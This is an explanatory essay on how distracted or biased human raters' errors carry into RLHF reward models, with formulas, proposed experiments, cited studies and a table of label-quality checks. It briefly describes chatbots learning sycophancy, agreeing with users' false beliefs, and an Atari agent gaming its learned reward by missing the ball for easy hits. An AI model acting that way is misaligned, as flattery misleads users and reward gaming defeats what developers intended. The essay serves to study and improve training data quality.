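With 217 raters per condition, the uncertainty range around a difference in accuracy would extend about 2.1 points either way. Testing the prediction that static ornament lowers accuracy by less than 1 point would require a fifth condition, a page with a permanent logo and border. A measured loss of more than about 3 points on that page would refute the prediction. A measured difference of zero would still be consistent with a loss of 2 points.

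If raters missed no more flaws beside the moving box than on the plain page, and the uncertainty range excluded an increase of 3 points, the prediction about rare or moving objects would be wrong. It would also count against the prediction if false alarms rose as much as misses, because raters who stop searching early should overlook flaws but not report ones that aren't there. If raters took longer to read but missed no more flaws, that would suggest that distraction slows people judging text, as it does in laboratory searches, without making them stop early.

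The claim about pop-ups depends on comparing the box that asks a question with the one that doesn't. If raters' accuracy with the two boxes differed by no more than 3 points, having to decide would not explain the harm. If accuracy fell as much on errors visible in a single sentence as on errors that require connecting paragraphs, the loss would still be real, but the result would be evidence against interrupted comprehension as the cause.

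Raters should favor a response with a moving object beside it when the two responses are equally good, but hardly at all when one is clearly better. If they choose that response in 50% of equal pairs, with an uncertainty range that excludes 53%, the prediction is wrong. It is also wrong if they favor the other response, though that might mean they used the extra viewing time to find faults. A bias just as strong among clearly unequal pairs would confirm that salience matters but contradict the gaze model behind the prediction.

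If re-reading protects raters who set their own pace, a tight time limit should widen the accuracy gap between the distracted groups and the plain-page group. If the gap stayed the same or shrank, and the uncertainty range excluded an extra loss of 3 points, re-reading would probably not explain the protection. Lower accuracy in every group, including the plain-page group, would show only that the limit was too short.

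## What distracted labels do to a trained model

If pop-ups lower the accuracy of a company's raters by three points, the effect on a model trained on their labels depends mostly on whether distracted raters make random mistakes or tend to make the same ones. Training largely averages out random mistakes, so the model may hardly change, but it learns shared mistakes as if they were preferences, which may leave a lasting flaw in its behavior.

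### From labels to a reward model

People can't score every answer a chatbot might give, so developers use preference labels to train a second model, called a *reward model*, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score, the reward. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

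The usual link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability that a rater prefers response A, and r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the two rewards. P is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is one point higher, and 95% when it is three points higher. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and use the labels to adjust the chatbot directly.

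### Random lapses

Suppose a rater guesses on a share λ of items, for instance because messages keep arriving during the decisive passage. If Δ is the true difference in reward, the rate at which raters choose A becomes

P = (1 − λ)σ(Δ) + λ/2

With Δ = 1 and λ = 0.2, the rate falls from 0.73 to 0.68. A reward model fitted to these labels would estimate the difference as about 0.78 instead of 1, but it would still score response A higher.

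Large differences shrink more than small ones. A true difference of 3 becomes 1.8, and no learned difference can exceed 2.2, because even a far better response loses half the time when raters guess. If raters lapse more often on long responses, the differences between long responses will also shrink more, which could distort comparisons between long and short ones.

Collecting more labels makes up for the lost precision. With λ = 0.2, finding out which of two close responses people prefer takes 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many labels. Developers can also account for guessing in the formula. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, so they fitted 0.9P + 0.05 to the labels instead of P. If people actually guessed 20% of the time, this correction would raise the estimate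 in the example from 0.78 to 0.87.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play nine Atari games. Annotators compared pairs of clips less than two seconds long, and a reward model learned from at most 6,800 labels. The human annotators mislabeled 5 to 10% of pairs. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced them with software that labeled clips by the true score and made mistakes at a chosen rate. Error rates of 5 to 10% had little effect in most games but significantly harmed performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs show no difference and few labels are informative, which probably makes each mistake more harmful.

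Later experiments tested language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, and trained reward models of two sizes. Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing that many labels is equivalent to raters guessing on an extra 20% of items, because half of all guesses are right by luck.

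Annoying advertisements lowered the accuracy of email labels by about 3 points. If distraction lowered raters' accuracy from 80% to 77% only because they guessed more often, they would be guessing on an extra 10% of items, since 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.77. That is equivalent to reversing 5% of labels, half the smallest share Wu tested. A reward model would probably lose less than a point of accuracy.

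Wu emphasizes a larger effect, a halving of the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses. This happened when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. But shrinking every difference in proportion doesn't change which response scores higher, and the scale of the rewards is arbitrary (Ibarz and colleagues rescaled theirs). It is more worrying that reversing 10% of labels changed which response the reward model scored higher in 11% of test pairs, although retraining on the original labels would probably change some of these too.

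Other experiments found larger losses with more noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 84% on a standard benchmark with its original labels, 76% when half were random, and 53%, close to chance, when all were random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as researchers reversed more labels, and that standard DPO was among the methods most affected.

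Real datasets already contain many errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Wu notes that researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of the dataset's comparisons. If every pair had a right answer and everyone made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each person was wrong about 25% of the time. The two estimates differ partly because it isn't clear when a difference in taste counts as an error. Wu added errors on top of this noise, as distraction would.

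Random labeling errors may bias rewards as well as make them noisier. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Length is easy to learn, so a model may still learn it when noise hides subtler qualities. Raters who guess at random, without favoring longer answers, could therefore still make a model favor them.

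It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest reward differences, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Distraction probably causes most of its errors on pairs with small reward differences. But Wu's result for those pairs is a worst case, because Wu reversed every label, and raters who guessed would still get half of them right.

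### Errors that point the same way

Distracted raters may also share a shortcut, such as choosing the more eye-catching response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe this kind of error with a simple formula. If raters normally prefer a response with probability p₀, and a share f of labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the average becomes

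p = p₀ + fδ

Suppose two responses are equally good, and raters choose the more eye-catching one 65% of the time when distracted and 50% of the time otherwise. If they are distracted for 20% of labels, the expected share of labels favoring that response is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53. Collecting more labels would estimate this share more precisely but wouldn't move it closer to the correct value of 0.50.

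A reward model that fits this rate gives the eye-catching response a reward 0.12 higher, and training the chatbot can amplify this difference. An idealized version of training multiplies the chance of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how strongly the developer pushes the chatbot towards high rewards, then rescales the chances to add up to 1. If half of the chatbot's responses were eye-catching before training, the share afterwards would be 53% with β = 1, 65% with β = 5 and 77% with β = 10. If 1% were eye-catching before training, β = 10 would raise the share to only 3%.

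Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied this mechanism for a different bias, chatbots' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

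They then had a chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the winner more likely to agree with the user when the rewards favored agreement, and less likely when they favored correction. This supports the theory of amplification, but they didn't trace the rewards back to the raters. Some reward models may simply have failed to recognize the correct answer.

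The Atari experiments show how a preference shared by annotators can distort a reward model. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, so an agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

An error that raters share can only teach the reward model a preference for something in the response itself, because the model's input doesn't include the rater's screen. If the software assigns sides at random, a flashing badge that draws every rater towards the left-hand response only adds random errors. But if raters prefer bold type, the reward model can learn to reward it. If they habitually skim the ends of responses, the model could learn that mistakes matter less there.

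### Panels with less information than they seem to have

Companies often have several people label the same item. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of n raters carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Five raters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and a correlation of just 0.1 within each group reduces them to the equivalent of 48.

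Raters' errors could be correlated if the raters all got the same group message, or if the same short timer cut them off before they finished reading a long response. Difficult items would also correlate errors, even without distraction. Correlation makes the average label less reliable, but it doesn't by itself push the average in one direction, as the shared preference for eye-catching responses does.

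Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people who label data for RLHF. For AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Human raters may share fewer errors than related models do, so these figures don't show how many independent judges a human panel is equivalent to.

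### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' condition during work, including their mood and attention, can shift their preferences, and that these shifts can carry over into the trained model. They describe a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no evidence that the effect has occurred in any particular model.

Their main concern is distress rather than distraction. They predict that raters who spend long periods with disturbing material will increasingly prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They expect the resulting models to offer this kind of support most when users are in distress, and to be slower to suggest practical help. Models trained with raters who worked under different conditions would therefore differ most on prompts from distressed users. On borderline safety questions, affected models would offer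 support more often and refuse less often.

The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, with at least five responses per prompt from each model. The pilot would compare three training stages of one model family. It can show whether the measures work, but not whether raters' condition caused a difference, especially since GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new comparisons used in preference training. A direct test of the prediction about raters requires companies' private records of who labeled what and when.

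A similar audit for distraction would be simpler. A company could log when it messaged all its raters and check whether their labels then shifted towards longer or more heavily formatted responses. Ideally, it would send the messages at random times, because one announcing a new batch of work would arrive just as the items changed.

Some evidence suggests that unreliable labels lean in one direction. In *Position* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They counted annotators as inconsistent if their scores for similar prompts were at least 15 points apart. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

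If their errors had been random, removing these people should not have shifted the average so much. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look more reliable than they are. Removing people at random would also reverse some close majorities.

Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and depended on the wording and content of the prompts. However, a person can pass an occasional check and still lose track during other items. In a second dataset, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers attribute this to the annotator having no real opinion, but a distracted person might give the same scores.

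### What each remedy can detect

Most checks on label quality are better at finding guesses than shared preferences.

| Remedy | Random guessing | Choosing by side | Shared preference for a feature, such as length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Yes, if they are as hard as ordinary items | Yes, if correct answers appear on both sides | Only if some correct answers lack the feature |
| Repeating items to the same rater | Yes | Only if the sides change | No |
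| Several raters per item | Yes, but differences in taste look similar | Only if raters see different arrangements | No |
| Swapping sides | Only if the same rater sees both arrangements | Yes | No |
| Filtering with reward models | Some clear mistakes | Some clear mistakes | No, and it may remove correct labels |

Gold items work best when raters can't recognize them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of check on 90 annotators. Ordinary-looking pairs with clear answers separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than items that told people which option to select. The researchers suggest choosing pairs on which a reward model is most certain, though these tend to be easy. A company worried that its raters share a preference for longer answers should add pairs in which the shorter answer is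 clearly correct.

Showing a rater the same item twice can help detect lapses without a known answer. If a rater guesses on a random 20% of items each time and is otherwise perfectly consistent, they will be careful both times on 64% of repeated items, and their labels will match on half of the rest, so 82% will match overall. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a rater is either careful both times or guesses both times, which would give 90%. Distractions come and go, so 82% seems more realistic, and lapses should be easier to detect than their model implies.

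By one estimate, expert checks would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on datasets with many close pairs. Checks that use repeated items usually need fewer, but they won't reveal a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater is perfectly consistent.

Repeating an item with the two responses on opposite sides helps identify the kind of error a rater is making. A careful rater will usually pick the same response again, a rater who guesses will do so half the time, and a rater who always chooses the left-hand response will switch to the other one.

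Asking raters to explain their choices is unlikely to expose mistakes. Wu had 50 people compare responses and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and many defended a choice they hadn't made. Someone who picked the wrong response because of a distraction might justify it just as easily.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data after it had been labeled, using four datasets. Removing suspicious labels generally worked better than reversing them. The most reliable method removed a comparison when most of six reward models disagreed with its label. Chatbots trained on the cleaned data matched or beat those trained on the original data in 65 to 77% of comparisons, according to an AI judge.

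This doesn't show that the method found raters' mistakes, because nobody knew which labels were wrong. When Yeh and Li inspected 50 of the removed comparisons in one dataset, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, and some had correct labels. If all six reward models had learned to favor long answers, the method would also remove labels from careful raters who had correctly chosen a short one.

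Testing the reward model on more labels from the same raters won't reveal a preference they share, because the test labels will reflect it too. A company could instead have people label some of the test items on a plain page, with no messages and plenty of time. If the reward model agreed less with those labels, particularly when the better answer was the plainer one, its training labels would probably reflect a shortcut that distraction had encouraged.
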